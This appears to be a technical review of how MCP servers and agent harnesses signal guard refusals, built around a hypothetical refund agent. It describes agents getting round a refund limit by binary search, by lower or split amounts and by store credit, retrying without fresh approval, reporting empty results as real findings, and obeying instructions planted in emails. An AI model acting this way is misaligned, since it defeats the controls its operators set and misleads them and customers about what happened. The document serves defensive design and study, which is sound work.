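The studies do not support a single rate, because they count different things. Davidovich and colleagues counted blocked actions without separating new approaches from repeats. In Dhuri's tests, only one of the five runs that the gate interrupted then sent another forbidden request. Anthropic rarely found attempts to get around a block when monitoring Opus 5, but most of the responses it monitored presumably did not follow a refusal, so the rate after a refusal could be far higher.

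The same refusal can lead to very different behaviour. Agents that received a 403 status in the restricted coding tasks often kept looking for another way, while those that received it in the repositories with an older route nearly always stopped and reported the problem. One likely reason is that the repositories explicitly marked the alternative as forbidden, while the coding agents had no information about the restrictions and often had a permitted alternative. The tasks and models also differed, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

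Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. In Munirathinam's experiments, the results varied with the model, whether authorisation was claimed, and whether the harness enforced the stop. The models' ages also matter, because a claim of authorisation had its largest effect on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and none of these studies repeated that test on models from late 2026.

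None of these studies measured whether agents search for a numerical threshold. Their guards mostly blocked particular websites, files, commands or text, and trying one alternative to these reveals little about the others. Affected runs averaged 10.5 network denials, about as many answers as a binary search needs to find the refund guard's limit to the dollar. But an agent would have to choose its amounts well to find the limit that quickly, and a count of denials can't show whether it would.

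Researchers could easily test this directly by giving agents a simulated refund tool with a hidden limit and recording every amount they try. If they varied the text of the refusal but kept the limit and the task the same, they could see how the wording affects whether agents stop, settle for the first amount that works or keep narrowing the range.

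## How protocols and software label a refusal

A harness can treat refusals and errors differently only if the reply to a call shows which it is. Without such a label, neither the model nor the harness can tell that a guard made a decision. An agent can still ignore the label, as the experiments with halt notices showed.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a server offers tools and a client, usually part of the harness, calls them. The version of the standard released on 28 July 2026 has two categories of failure, and neither is meant for refusals (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

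### Two kinds of failure in MCP

The *Tools* page of the Model Context Protocol specification defines a protocol error as a problem with the request itself or with the server, such as a malformed message or a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The client receives a numbered error code instead of a result. Models are unlikely to be able to fix such problems, so clients may choose whether to show them these errors.

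A tool execution error arrives inside an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true. The specification uses this category for failures in outside services, business logic errors and invalid input, such as a date in the wrong format or a value out of range. It describes these errors as feedback that models can use to "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters", and clients should pass them to the model for that purpose.

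The same page requires servers to control access to their tools and recommends that a person always be able to deny a call. But it doesn't mention calls refused by a guard or a person under either error category. A developer will probably label a refusal as a tool execution error, because a 900-dollar refund looks like an out-of-range value and the shop's limit is business logic. For either problem, the specification advises adjusting the call and retrying, which is how the refund agent begins its search for the limit.

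Existing products mix refusals with ordinary errors. Veeva Vault, a document system for life-science companies, reports a lack of permission for a document the same way it reports an invalid argument. Adobe's *Tool-level errors* (2026) lists insufficient permissions as a business logic error, along with a resource that the tool could not find.

In pmcp, a kit for building MCP servers in Rust, one error type covers any rejected call whose input the model should correct. The kit's examples include a database query without a row limit and a deletion that the policy doesn't allow. Adding a row limit makes the query comply with the policy, but no correction makes the deletion acceptable. The model receives both rejections with `isError` set to true.

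The specification's advice to retry is for developers and normally doesn't appear in a model's context. It affects agents indirectly, through the error messages that tool authors write and the harnesses designed on the assumption that the agent will try again after each one.

### Why validation errors became visible to the model

The June 2025 version of MCP listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, and developers could not easily tell the two apart. In August 2025, the GitHub user fredericbarthelet (2025) proposed in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* that all invalid input be treated as a tool execution error. The MCP project accepted the proposal, SEP-1303.

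The proposal gives the example of a flight-booking tool. The tool's input schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts, can require a date in the form dd/mm/yyyy but can't require a future date. If a model sent 12/12/2024 in August 2025, a server following the old practice might return code -32602 with the message "Invalid params". The client would handle this protocol error itself, so the model would get no feedback and might send another past date. According to the proposal, the coding editor Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 when users gave only a day and month, and then repeated the same call three times.

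After the change, the model reads that dates must be in the future and that today is 08/08/2025, so it sends 12/12/2025 and the booking succeeds. The proposal predicts much higher completion rates but reports no measurements. Its reasoning is still sound for real mistakes. A traveller who asks for a flight on 12 December means the next one, so the corrected date is closer to what they wanted.

Like the past date, the 900-dollar refund is in a valid format but falls on the wrong side of a boundary that the schema doesn't show. However, lowering the amount isn't a correction the way changing the date is, and MCP's fields don't distinguish the two cases.

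### What happens to a thrown exception

Software kits can remove a distinction that a developer made on purpose. According to the documentation for MCP's TypeScript kit, the kit catches any exception a tool throws and turns it into a result with `isError` set to true. The result keeps the exception's message as text but drops its type. If a refund tool throws one type of exception for a refusal and another for a lost database connection, the model receives two results that differ only in their wording.

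The kit does the same even if the developer deliberately throws a protocol error. It lets through only one exception, a request for the user to open a web address. The documentation advises tool authors to include a recovery hint in the text, since the model has no other information to act on.

A gateway in front of the tool has more options, because it can answer before the tool's code runs or replace the tool's answer afterwards. Kindo's *MCP API errors* describes a server that sends a protocol error with code -32000 when the organisation's data-loss policy blocks a result. The error includes a short machine-readable reason, and the document calls the error terminal, meaning that a retry produces the same outcome.

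This keeps the refusal out of the category that encourages retries, but it may also hide the refusal from the model. The agent could then repeat the call because it lacks information, as Cursor did with its dates. The code also conflicts with the Model Context Protocol's current recommendation that new codes lie outside the range from -32768 to -32000.

In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) measured how much a program can learn from a failed MCP result without interpreting its text. He deliberately caused 21 failures on ten public servers, mostly by calling tools that didn't exist or sending invalid arguments. From the result's fields alone, a program could detect 18 of the failures, choose a broad response, such as repairing the request, for eight, and identify the specific cause of none. Someone who also read the text could detect all 21 and identify the cause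 of 19.

None of the 21 results in Mehan's sample showed whether repeating the call was safe. The July 2026 version of MCP has no standard field for a failure's cause, the right response, how long to wait or whether a repeat is safe. Mehan's sample is small and includes no refusal by a policy guard, and he avoided provoking rate limits and timeouts, where such fields would matter most. These limits do not affect the finding about MCP, which is based on the standard itself.

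### Whether a refusal should count as an error

A server that uses MCP's ordinary result has to set `isError` to true or false, and both values can mislead.

If the value is true, the refusal looks like any correctable mistake and can set off retries by the model or the harness. Monitoring software may also count the refusal as a fault, so a working guard can look like an outage. But software that checks only this field won't record a refund that never took place. Like AWS's gateway, a policy proxy documented on Docs.rs, a site for Rust libraries, uses true for denied calls. Its developers wanted the model to receive the denial as part of the conversation and pass it on to the user.

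If the value is false, the harness may log the refund as complete and close the customer's complaint. The model may also misread the result and tell the customer that the money is coming. In three of Mehan's 21 failures, the text described a failure but the result was marked as a success. The problem can be hard to spot because servers report failures in several places. World Monitor's *MCP error catalog* shows that a failure in that service can appear in any or all of the HTTP status, the protocol's error code and an envelope inside the result's text. A client that checks only the HTTP status and the error code will miss a failure that appears only in the text.

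The best measurements of how agents misread such results come from Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*. Singh gave four models routine requests, such as looking up an account balance, and replaced each tool's answer with one that contained no usable data: an empty list, a null value, a record with only an identifier, or an unfamiliar code, "errorcode_x74". Every replacement had the status code for success.

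Agents presented the failure as a real finding, such as a balance of zero, in 56.6 percent of the 396 valid runs and acknowledged a technical problem in 43.2 percent. Some of the findings Singh counts as fabricated are defensible, because an empty list with a success status can mean no records exist. The models were also old (two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3), and no guard was involved. The study supports only a general warning that an agent may build a confident answer on a result marked as a success that shows no completed action.

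Singh excluded a further 84 runs that ended in errors, mostly because the agent reached its step limit. In 37 of them, the agent had received the unfamiliar code. She attributes this to the Llama models, which tended to keep retrying when they did not recognise a code. Llama models produced 81 of the 84 runs. A weak model could also keep retrying if a refusal consists only of a private code, such as "E-1187".

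Singh also looked for the opposite mistake, in which a tool breaks and the agent blames a policy that doesn't exist. This happened once in the 396 runs. When she added a sentence about privacy and data security to the agents' instructions, it happened in 15 of 380 runs, and nine of those 15 involved medical records. So when an operator reads "I cannot access this record for privacy reasons", the cause may be a fault rather than a refusal.

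Evidence from current models suggests that the text of an error message can strongly affect what agents do next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, on tasks in which one tool call failed. When the failure was due to a rate limit, agents had to repeat the call to complete the task. They completed 59 percent of tasks when the message was "Operation failed", but only 5 percent when it named the rate limit, because most of them stopped. They also stopped in at least 89 percent of trials when the message reported a missing permission without suggesting a remedy.

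These models tried again after a vague failure message and usually stopped after a stated restriction. But when the mistake was in the agent's own call, such as a missing field or a wrong unit, agents corrected it about equally often whichever message they received. A refusal that contains only "amount too high" resembles such a mistake, so agents may well try to correct it. Xu and Wu did not test a hidden limit, so this remains a prediction.

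None of these studies changed only `isError` and kept the text the same, so they don't show which value is better. The choice depends mainly on which client reads the result. A server with unknown clients should use `true`, because a client that reads only that field would otherwise record a success. A developer who controls both the server and the harness can use `false` and state the refusal in fields that the harness always checks.

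### A refusal result for the refund agent

Suppose the customer's order has the number 5512, and the shop runs both the refund server and the harness. When the guard refuses the call for 900 dollars, the server could return this result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "isError": false,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Refused. No money was refunded. Do not try another amount or another tool for this order. You may ask a supervisor with request_approval, quoting decision d-7f3a."
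  }],
  "structuredContent": {
    "outcome": "refused",
    "action_performed": false,
    "retryable": false,
    "refusal_scope": {
      "order": "5512",
      "actions": ["refund", "store_credit"]
    },
    "decision_id": "d-7f3a",
    "permitted_next_step": "request_approval"
  }
}
```

MCP defines the four outer fields. The value "complete" distinguishes this result from an input-required result, which a server uses to ask for missing information. The `content` field holds text for the model, and `structuredContent` holds data for software. MCP also recommends repeating the data as text for older clients, but the example omits this copy for brevity.

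No standard defines the six fields inside `structuredContent`, so a harness will ignore them unless it has specific code to handle each one.

**`outcome`** marks the reply as a guard's decision, and the harness has to read this field before any retry component acts on the reply. A retry component typically wraps the function that calls the tool and reruns that function if it throws an exception. The code that recognises refusals therefore belongs inside the wrapper, where it can return the refusal as an ordinary value. If the guard's kit throws an exception, this code should catch that specific type and build the result from it. If the retry component also retries certain returned results, it should skip any whose `outcome` is "refused".

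**`action_performed`** records whether the refund took place. The server should derive it from the payment system, not have a developer set it by hand. It is false here because the guard stopped the refund before payment. In other cases, the tool may have acted before the refusal, as when Kindo's data-loss policy blocks a result on its way out. After a timeout, it is unclear whether the payment went through, so the server must not report false. The harness should mark a refund as complete only if this field is true and the result includes a payment reference.

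**`retryable`** is ambiguous on its own because false could still allow a retry with changed parameters. For example, another Rust library documented on Docs.rs advises against retrying after invalid input unless the parameters change. In the refund result, false has to rule out both identical and changed retries. The harness should pass the value to every retry component it controls, and assume false if the field is missing from a reply to a call that moves money.

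`refusal_scope` removes the ambiguity by listing which later calls the refusal also covers. Here it includes store credit, which the agent might otherwise offer as a substitute. The harness can compare each new call with the stored scope and return the same refusal without contacting the server. The scope needs named fields because software can't reliably match a call against a sentence.

**`decision_id`** connects the refusal to an entry in the guard's log. The harness should keep it unchanged and include it in any report or handover. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes guards compiled from a company's written policies, gives an example in which a guard blocked a repeated flight booking. The agent passed the customer to a person and quoted the rule's identifier, so that person could look up the rule. An identifier also helps with the invented policies Singh describes, because an operator can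 check whether a claimed refusal has an entry in the log. MCP no longer has sessions that connect one call to the next, so a server needs an explicit value like this to relate a later request to the decision. Knowing the identifier must not authorise anything, so the server should check the caller's authority each time.

**`permitted_next_step`** names a tool the agent can use to escalate. The harness should leave the call to the agent instead of making it automatically, but it should check that the agent has the tool. Xu and Wu surveyed 150 widely used MCP servers and found that about half of the 949 error messages that suggested a next step depended on something the server could not know about the caller. In their experiment, agents recovered from a missing permission in 28 percent of trials when the message asked them to re-authorise and in 53 percent when it named the login tool. Escalation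 may work similarly, although they did not test it.

The values are only as reliable as the server that sends them. Mehan recommends that a client check a server's statements about retries and side effects against its own records, and stop safely if it receives a code it doesn't recognize. A harness that uses tools from unknown providers should not let "retryable: true" override its own rule against repeating payments.

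The refund tool's output schema, which describes the structured data it may return, also has to allow for refusals. If the schema requires a payment reference, the refusal above would not match it. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes for July 2026, output schemas may now use any keyword in JSON Schema, the language for such descriptions. The shop can therefore define two alternatives, a completed refund with a reference and a refusal without one. An advantage of setting `isError` to false is that the TypeScript kit then checks the refusal against the schema. It skips this check when the flag is true, so a misspelled `retryable` could go unnoticed.

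The developer of a separate gateway may not want to add fields to another developer's output, and can instead use `_meta`, a place for extra information in Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages. MCP's naming rules let developers put their own prefix before a field's name and reserve certain prefixes for the standard. Two companies can therefore each define a refusal field without a name clash, but the rules don't give those fields a shared meaning.

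### Designs that separate refusals from errors

Rivera, in *Keep a refusal from becoming a success*, a tutorial for the assistant-building framework Rasa, presents the most complete separation. The assistant in the tutorial orders replacement bank cards. Its tool can return five outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | Can the caller change it now? |
|---|---|---|
| `ok` | The tool ordered a card | Not applicable |
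| `step_up_required` | Nothing | Yes, by proving their identity more strongly |
| `cooling_off` | Nothing, because the address is too new | No |
| `duplicate` | Nothing new, because an order already exists | Not applicable |
| `refused` | Nothing | No |

The tool also returns a field called `ok`, which is true only for a new order or a duplicate. The code calculates it from the outcome, so a developer can't accidentally set it to true for a refusal. A refusal also can't include an order reference. Under its instructions, the assistant may promise a card only if `ok` is true and a reference is present.

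Rivera separates `step_up_required` from `cooling_off` because only the first leaves the caller something to do. An assistant that offered to try again shortly after a `cooling_off` refusal would be looking for a way around a rule that is meant to have none. The instructions therefore list forbidden alternatives, including sending the card elsewhere and raising the request later. Rivera reasons that an instruction not to proceed does not also forbid reaching the same result another way. The tutorial reports no tests, so it gives no evidence of how well agents follow this design.

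Agent Assembly's separate exception type similarly lets developers catch blocked calls without also catching network failures. The toolkit has another type for errors in evaluating a policy, so a program can tell a refusal from a broken guard. The difference matters because a broken guard may work again in a minute, while a refusal will stand. Kindo's server gives the two cases separate reasons but describes both as terminal.

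The exception for a blocked MCP tool includes the names of the tool and the server but not which later calls the refusal covers, so the developer has to work that out. One option in the manual is to continue with a fallback. For the refund agent, that could mean offering store credit, which would defeat the limit.

Inherence, a company that offers a hosted guard, has drafted a proposal to add a policy denial to MCP that is separate from ordinary tool failure. Each decision would include its kind and identifiers for the policy and a receipt, which could be a cryptographic proof of the decision. A server could also declare in advance that it enforces policies. The draft leaves open whether these declarations apply to a whole server or to single tools, and how much a denial should disclose about the violation. The listed decision fields don't include the refusal's scope or a permitted next step,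 so an agent could recognise the refusal and still not know whether to try 450 dollars.

Keycard's *Allow one tool, deny the next* describes refusals at its gateway as policy records rather than application errors. A refused call never reaches the service behind the gateway, so it doesn't appear in the service's error log. This helps people who read the logs, but the agent still needs a reply, and the gateway's record does not determine what that reply looks like.

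### The case for keeping refusals among the errors

Other developers treat refusals as errors but add a category to each error. One example is the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), a standard for agents that buy advertising. AdCP's *Interface TaskErrorDetail* describes an error object that can include a code, a suggestion, a waiting time and a `recovery` field set to "transient", "correctable" or "terminal". Prebid's *Error Codes*, which covers software for this protocol, classifies the error for a valid login without sufficient permission as terminal.

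The main argument for this design is that it is safe in software that doesn't recognize the new fields. Almost every program can handle errors, so one that ignores the category still won't treat the refusal as a completed refund. A harness that reads the category can stop after a terminal error, as it would after a separate refusal result. Developers can also use the design in a guard without waiting for a new standard.

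However, the category must be present and correct. AdCP's `recovery` field is optional, so each client needs a rule for errors without it. The Rust library with the advice against resending invalid input unchanged also has a code for policy blocks, but that code's description includes no advice about retries. It is also easy to put a limit in the wrong category. Prebid's list classes an exhausted budget as correctable, which makes sense for an advertiser who can add money or buy less. A developer who copied that classification for the refund limit would be signaling to the harness that the agent may retry with a smaller amount.

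A category is also of little use if the model can't infer the right response from it. Mehan showed two small models each of his 21 failures five times and asked them to choose a response. Adding a code for the cause did not help. The larger model, with about 3 billion parameters, chose the preferred response 42 times out of 105 without the code and 39 times with it. When the message included the recommended action, it chose the preferred response 95 or 105 times, depending on the format. This mostly shows that the model could follow an instruction, and larger models may need less help. Still, it is a reason to put the permitted next step in the text as well as in a field.

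In a single harness under one developer's control, a refusal can be either a separate result or a categorised error, as long as the harness identifies it, defines its scope and excludes it from automatic retries. A separate result works better if the harness retries every error by default, and a categorised error works better if the harness treats any result that isn't an error as a success.

Neither approach should mark every refusal as final. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a guard that rejects a call, returns the rule the call broke, and asks the model to try again. In one example, the agent was about to disclose several patients' social security numbers, and the feedback limited it to the number of the relevant patient. The agent could then rebuild its answer from that patient's record, and the guard would check the new call and the origin of its data before allowing it. A rule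 that refusals are never retryable would have blocked an answer that the policy permitted.

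## When another attempt is legitimate

An agent may retry a refused call after meeting a missing precondition or getting a missing approval from someone else. If neither would change the guard's decision, the refusal is final for that run.

### Preconditions, approvals and final refusals

Suppose the guard refuses the 900-dollar refund because nobody has checked who the customer is. A precondition is missing, so the agent should ask for the customer's email address, look up the account and send the same call again. This retry is legitimate because the guard now has the information it lacked, and the amount is still 900 dollars.

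The guard may then refuse because the shop requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above 340 dollars. The agent can't give this approval, so it should send the request to a supervisor with the amount unchanged and tell the customer that the supervisor has to decide.

If the order is too old for a refund and nobody at the shop can waive that rule, the refusal is final. The agent should tell the customer and stop. It shouldn't try a smaller amount or offer store credit unless the shop has said it may.

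A retry is legitimate when the agent repeats the same call after a missing precondition is met or a missing approval is granted. An agent searching for the guard's limit changes only the amount. A harness can tell these apart by comparing the arguments of the two calls.

Real policies mix all of these cases. The benchmark policies in *NOMOS* require a retail agent to identify the customer first and to get an explicit yes before changing an order. They also forbid an airline agent from modifying a basic economy flight. NOMOS's rules either block a call while a condition holds or block it until a condition holds, but a rule's type doesn't show whether the agent can resolve a refusal. The rules on unidentified customers and basic economy flights both block a call while a condition holds, yet the agent can resolve the first refusal by looking up the customer and can do nothing about the second.

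NOMOS also keeps a table of the tools that can clear each condition. A guard could use such a table to tell the agent whether a retry might succeed, but NOMOS uses it to find rules that make their own preconditions impossible to meet. For example, a language model turned the instruction to identify customers first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers. This defect appeared in 4 of the 53 draft retail rules, and NOMOS repaired it by exempting the lookup tools. But NOMOS checks rules one at a time, so two rules can still block the tools needed to satisfy each other. Developers should therefore test that an agent can carry out any remedy a refusal suggests.

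### Approval through MCP's input-required result

The example refusal for order 5512 sent the agent to a separate approval tool. MCP also lets a server ask for approval as part of the refund call by returning an input-required result, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) explains. For the refund, the process would be:

1. The agent calls the refund tool for 900 dollars on order 5512.
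2. The server finds that the amount needs approval. It returns an input-required result and makes no payment.
3. The harness shows the server's question to a person and collects the answer.
4. The harness sends the original call again with the same arguments, a new request identifier and the answer.
5. The server checks the approval and either pays the refund or refuses it.

The result in step 2 could look like this:

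```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "refund_approval": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Approve a refund of 900 dollars for order 5512?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
          "required": ["approved"]
        }
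      }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "protected text that only the server reads"
}
```

The `requestState` field holds whatever the server needs to resume the call. The harness must return it unchanged in step 4, so the server doesn't have to keep a connection open while the person decides. The model doesn't need to take part in steps 3 and 4, so it has no opportunity to try 450 dollars instead.

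The server can't rely on every client to follow these rules. A faulty or compromised client could attach the approval for 900 dollars to a call for 9,000 dollars, or to another order. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) describes a similar attack on a tool that deletes files. The server stores the current step and a list of three files in unprotected text. The client changes the text to skip the confirmation step and replace the three files with a system file, and the server proceeds as if someone had agreed.

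To prevent this, the server should bind the approval to the exact arguments. It can compute a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any argument changes, and include it in `requestState`. For a refund, the digest should cover the order, amount, currency and receiving account. The server then signs `requestState` with a secret key so that it can detect any change a client makes. When the call comes back, the server computes the digest again. If the amount is now 901 dollars, the digests differ and the server rejects the call.

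An approval has to be bound to everything that matters to the approver. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates an agent that asks to run a destructive script on a production database. The server signs the names of the database cluster and the script, along with the time. It rejects a retry if the names don't match or more than five minutes have passed. But the signature doesn't cover the script's contents, so the approval would remain valid if someone edited the script in the meantime.

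A signature also doesn't stop a client from using the same approval twice. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to enforce single use where it matters. The refund server therefore needs a record of used approvals, or one approval could lead to two payments of 900 dollars.

| Part of the approval | What MCP provides | What the implementer must add |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and resuming | The message format and the rules for the retried call | The screen where a person answers |
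| Protection against tampering | A requirement, if the state affects authorisation | The signing method and secret keys |
| Binding to the caller and arguments | A recommendation | The identity check and the choice of arguments |
| Expiry | A recommendation | The time limit |
| Single use | A requirement for servers that need it | The record of used approvals |
| The approver's authority | Nothing in the input-required result | Proof of who approved the call |
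| A limit on repeated questions | Nothing | A maximum in the server and the harness |

It is easy to overlook whether the approver has the authority to approve. With an input-required result, the server requests information from the client's user, who in a support chat may be the customer. The signed text proves what the server asked but not who answered. If the harness lets the model answer the request, the agent can approve a refund it is trying to issue.

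In a safer design, the supervisor logs in to a separate system and the server looks up the decision there. MCP supports this because an input-required result can contain `requestState` without a question. The harness can send the same `requestState` back later, and the server can check whether the supervisor has decided. If the client can't complete the approval process, Körbächer recommends a clean refusal over an unsafe fallback.

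### Why a retry needs its own authorisation

Approval for a first attempt doesn't necessarily cover a second. In the NOMOS booking case, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the booking tool rejected the agent's call because of a data-format error. The agent retried without telling the customer. The guard refused the retry because the airline's policy required confirmation before each change, and the customer's confirmation covered only the first attempt.

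The refusal named the rule, and the customer was still in the conversation, so the agent could have asked the customer to confirm again instead of handing the conversation to a person. An agent can respond safely to a refusal but still mistake a missing approval for a final answer.

*NOMOS* treats each retry as a new authorisation event because an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the user approved. Even fixing a date format error can change the booking, since 03/04/2027 could mean 3 April or 4 March. The price may also have changed since the user agreed, and several small changes by the agent can add up to a different booking.

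Limiting a confirmation to a single use and binding it to exact arguments prevent different mistakes. NOMOS's guard accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't invent a confirmation. But this also seems to prevent the guard from comparing a booking with the details the agent described before the customer said yes. Single use limits the damage to one attempt, and binding would also ensure that this attempt matches what the customer approved.

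Requiring a new confirmation every time can block calls in runs that succeed without the rule. NOMOS replayed its rules on earlier runs that had no guard. In the runs that the benchmark had counted as successful, the rules would have refused five of the six calls to one tool, mainly because earlier changes had used up the confirmation. In live tests with Gemma 4, an open-weight model, the full set of rules did not significantly reduce task success on the airline or retail benchmark. The confirmation rule still accounted for 61 percent of the 226 refusals in the airline tests and 84 percent of the 208 in the retail tests.

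The policy also needs to specify whether one confirmation can cover several changes. Without a guard, 66.3 percent of the agent's airline changes broke the policy if each change needed its own confirmation, compared with 36.8 percent if one confirmation could cover a group of changes announced together.

A timeout may justify retrying an approved refund without a new approval. If the approval is bound to that exact refund and the retry has the same idempotency key, the payment system will not pay twice, so the server can treat the retry as a continuation of the approved payment. If the agent changes the amount or uses a new key, it needs a new approval.

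### When the guard explains how to correct a call

Sometimes a call has to change before the guard can allow it. The guard in *Environment Steering*, which stopped an agent from disclosing several patients' social security numbers, handles this with a method called constraint-aware retry. It returns the broken rule and the tables from which the agent should take the arguments. The agent then writes a database command that builds a new call from those tables. If the new call also breaks a rule, the guard returns the new violation.

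In one example, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. During checkout, the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to buy another product. The guard blocks that purchase because the product number came from the email, and directs the agent to the user's order history. The agent then switches back to the product the user wanted. By contrast, an agent that lowers a refund from 900 to 450 dollars moves away from what the user wanted.

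The researchers compared three responses to a violation on AgentDyn, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material agents read. They kept the rules the same and ran the agent on Qwen3 235B, a 2025 open-weight model.

| Response to a violation | Change in task success compared with no guard |
|---|---|
| End the run | −36.2% |
| Return a general message that the call broke a security policy | −10.5% |
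| Return the violated rule and guidance | +6.5% |

Attacks succeeded about 0 percent of the time in all three conditions, because the guard checked every call regardless of what it told the agent. Most runs broke a rule at least once, so ending the run on a violation cut most of them short. The comparison used only one model, and the rules often steered an agent back to its task after an attack had diverted it. These results don't show that guidance would be equally safe for a numerical limit.

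Across four benchmarks, constraint-aware retry reduced attack success from 30–74 percent to 0.2–14 percent. It usually improved task success too, but Kimi K2.5 completed fewer tasks on one benchmark because some rules were too strict.

The same mechanism also delivers final refusals. One rule generated for a task to buy a smart watch blocked every money transfer, because it allowed transfers only to a placeholder that matched no real account. The refusal included instructions not to send money to any account and to continue through the shop's checkout. Although the software labels this a retry, the agent should return to the permitted task rather than attempt another transfer.

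A guard that applied constraint-aware retry to the refund limit could return "the amount must not exceed 340 dollars" and check the next call. The agent could then split the refund into calls that each satisfy the rule and pay the full 900 dollars without a supervisor's approval.

### Cobo's correctable denials

Cobo offers a wallet service that lets agents transfer digital assets. Its guide to handling refusals distinguishes a denial, which blocks an operation outright, from a pending approval, which means the operation exceeds a threshold and the owner must sign off first. The refund above 340 dollars would be a pending approval in this system if the shop lets supervisors approve larger refunds.

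A denial includes machine-readable guidance so that the agent can correct the operation and retry without human help. The software passes the denial to the model as ordinary tool output. Cobo describes a denied operation as one the agent may not perform at all. Since a corrected retry is allowed, the denial must apply only to that particular transfer, not to every transfer toward the same goal.

The guide recommends capping retries to prevent infinite loops. It also tells developers to escalate to the owner when a transfer exceeds a daily or monthly limit, on the grounds that changing the transfer's parameters can't fix that. A smaller transfer could fit within what remains of the day's allowance, but escalating is still better because it stops the agent from using up that allowance without asking.

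Cobo's design is sound when the limit is not secret, a cap on the total prevents the agent from splitting a large payment, and a smaller payment would be useful to the owner. An owner who sets a spending limit for their own agent may have no reason to hide it. If the agent knows the limit, it can propose an acceptable amount without searching for one.

For refunds, the cap should apply to each order. If the cap is 340 dollars and the refund is 900, the agent can offer 340 and ask a supervisor about the other 560. Splitting the refund doesn't get around the cap because the guard counts the first 340 dollars against every later call for that order. With only a daily cap of 2,000 dollars, for example, the agent could still pay the full 900 in three parts.

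The same design helps an agent search for the limit if the denial omits it but encourages a smaller request. Allowing at most three retries would not prevent the damage. In the unintended search described earlier, the first three retries were for 450, 225 and 337 dollars. The guard allowed the last two, for a total of 562 dollars, above the 340-dollar limit, and the agent did not ask anyone for approval.

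## What the wording of a refusal reveals

Giving a reason in a refusal helps an honest agent recover, but it can also show a probing agent where the guard's limit lies. If the guard answers the 900-dollar refund call with "customer not identified", the agent knows to look up the customer and try again. If the answer is "above the limit of 340 dollars", the agent learns the limit without a binary search. The person writing the message can't choose which kind of agent will read it, and one agent can be both kinds in a single run, as when the refund agent set out to fix an error and ended up narrowing down the limit.

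An agent can repeat a refusal message to a customer, or to an attacker whose instructions it has picked up from an email. A shop should therefore assume that any reason it gives the agent may reach the person asking for the money.

### Four replies to the same call

Suppose the agent knows that any limit is a whole number of dollars from $0 to $1,000, and it sends the call for $900. The guard could reply in at least four ways.

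| Reply | What the agent can conclude | Limits still possible | What an honest agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The refund failed, perhaps because of a fault | Up to 1,001 | Check the order and guess |
| "Refused" | A guard decided against the call | 900 if the amount was the reason, otherwise 1,001 | Stop and escalate |
| "Above the limit" | The amount was the reason | 900 | Escalate, or offer less if the shop allows it |
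| "Above the limit of 340" | The exact limit | 1 | The same, without guessing an amount |

A guard that blocks a call without replying reveals the least about that call, but an agent can still find the limit by binary search, which needs only two outcomes that the agent can tell apart. If a 500-dollar refund gets no reply and a 250-dollar refund goes through, the agent has learned as much as it would have from an explicit refusal. An honest agent, however, may mistake the silence for a timeout and send the refund again.

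The word "refused" hides the cause, which is useful when there are several plausible ones, such as an unidentified customer, an order that is too old or the wrong currency. It hides much less when the tool has few arguments. The refund tool in AWS's tutorial has only one field, the amount, so a caller can easily guess what to change. Even the instruction "do not try another amount", in the example refusal for order 5512, suggests that the amount mattered. The instruction is probably still worth including, because an agent might otherwise consider a smaller refund a reasonable correction.

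The largest difference in the table is between "above the limit" and the same message with the limit stated. Stating the limit saves the caller the ten further calls it might otherwise need to find it. A message that gives the distance to the limit reveals just as much, since a caller told "560 dollars too high" can subtract 560 from the amount it requested to get the limit of 340.

Vaguer hints also speed up a search. If the guard labels each refused request as slightly, moderately or far above the limit, the caller can see four different replies instead of two. In the best case, five calls could then be enough instead of ten, because 4^5 and 2^10 both equal 1,024.

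An honest agent rarely needs this detail. A refusal can include the next step without the cause. If the shop wants a supervisor to decide on the full 900 dollars, "Refused. Ask a supervisor" is as useful to the agent as a message that also gives the limit.

### Experiments that added a reason

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that uses a language model to answer five fixed questions about each proposed call, such as whether its arguments fit the user's request. A short list of fixed rules then turns the answers into a decision. In the paper's main example, Alice asks her agent to return 1,500 dollars to Bob, but her transaction history contains a planted instruction to pay Eve. The guard blocks the payment to Eve and returns a warning that the user didn't specify this recipient. The agent then pays Bob.

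To measure the effect of such warnings, the researchers chose 70 cases with planted instructions in which the guard had denied a call. They ran each case with three kinds of refusal: an explanation of which condition had failed, the message "Tool call denied" alone, and a silent refusal. The agent and the guard both used MiniMax-M2.7, an open-weight model.

| Refusal | Completed the user's task (all 70 cases) | Completed it after a denial | Had at least two denied calls |
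|---|---|---|---|
| With a reason | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| Generic | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| Silent | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The last two columns cover only runs with a denial. They don't show how often the agent repeated a call unchanged, because two denials in a run could involve quite different calls. The agent made an average of 4.9 further tool calls after a refusal with a reason and 4.3 after a generic one, so the reason seems to have redirected the agent rather than stopped it.

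The agent finished no more often after a generic refusal than after silence, which suggests that giving a reason mattered more than replying at all. But the percentages imply that only 40 runs in the generic condition and 43 in the silent one had a denial. With groups of about this size, the difference of 14 percentage points between the generic refusal and the one with a reason could easily be chance.

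Reducing retries also matters for safety if a guard's verdicts vary. Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 queries to their guard 20 times, and it gave the same verdict every time for only 21 of the queries.
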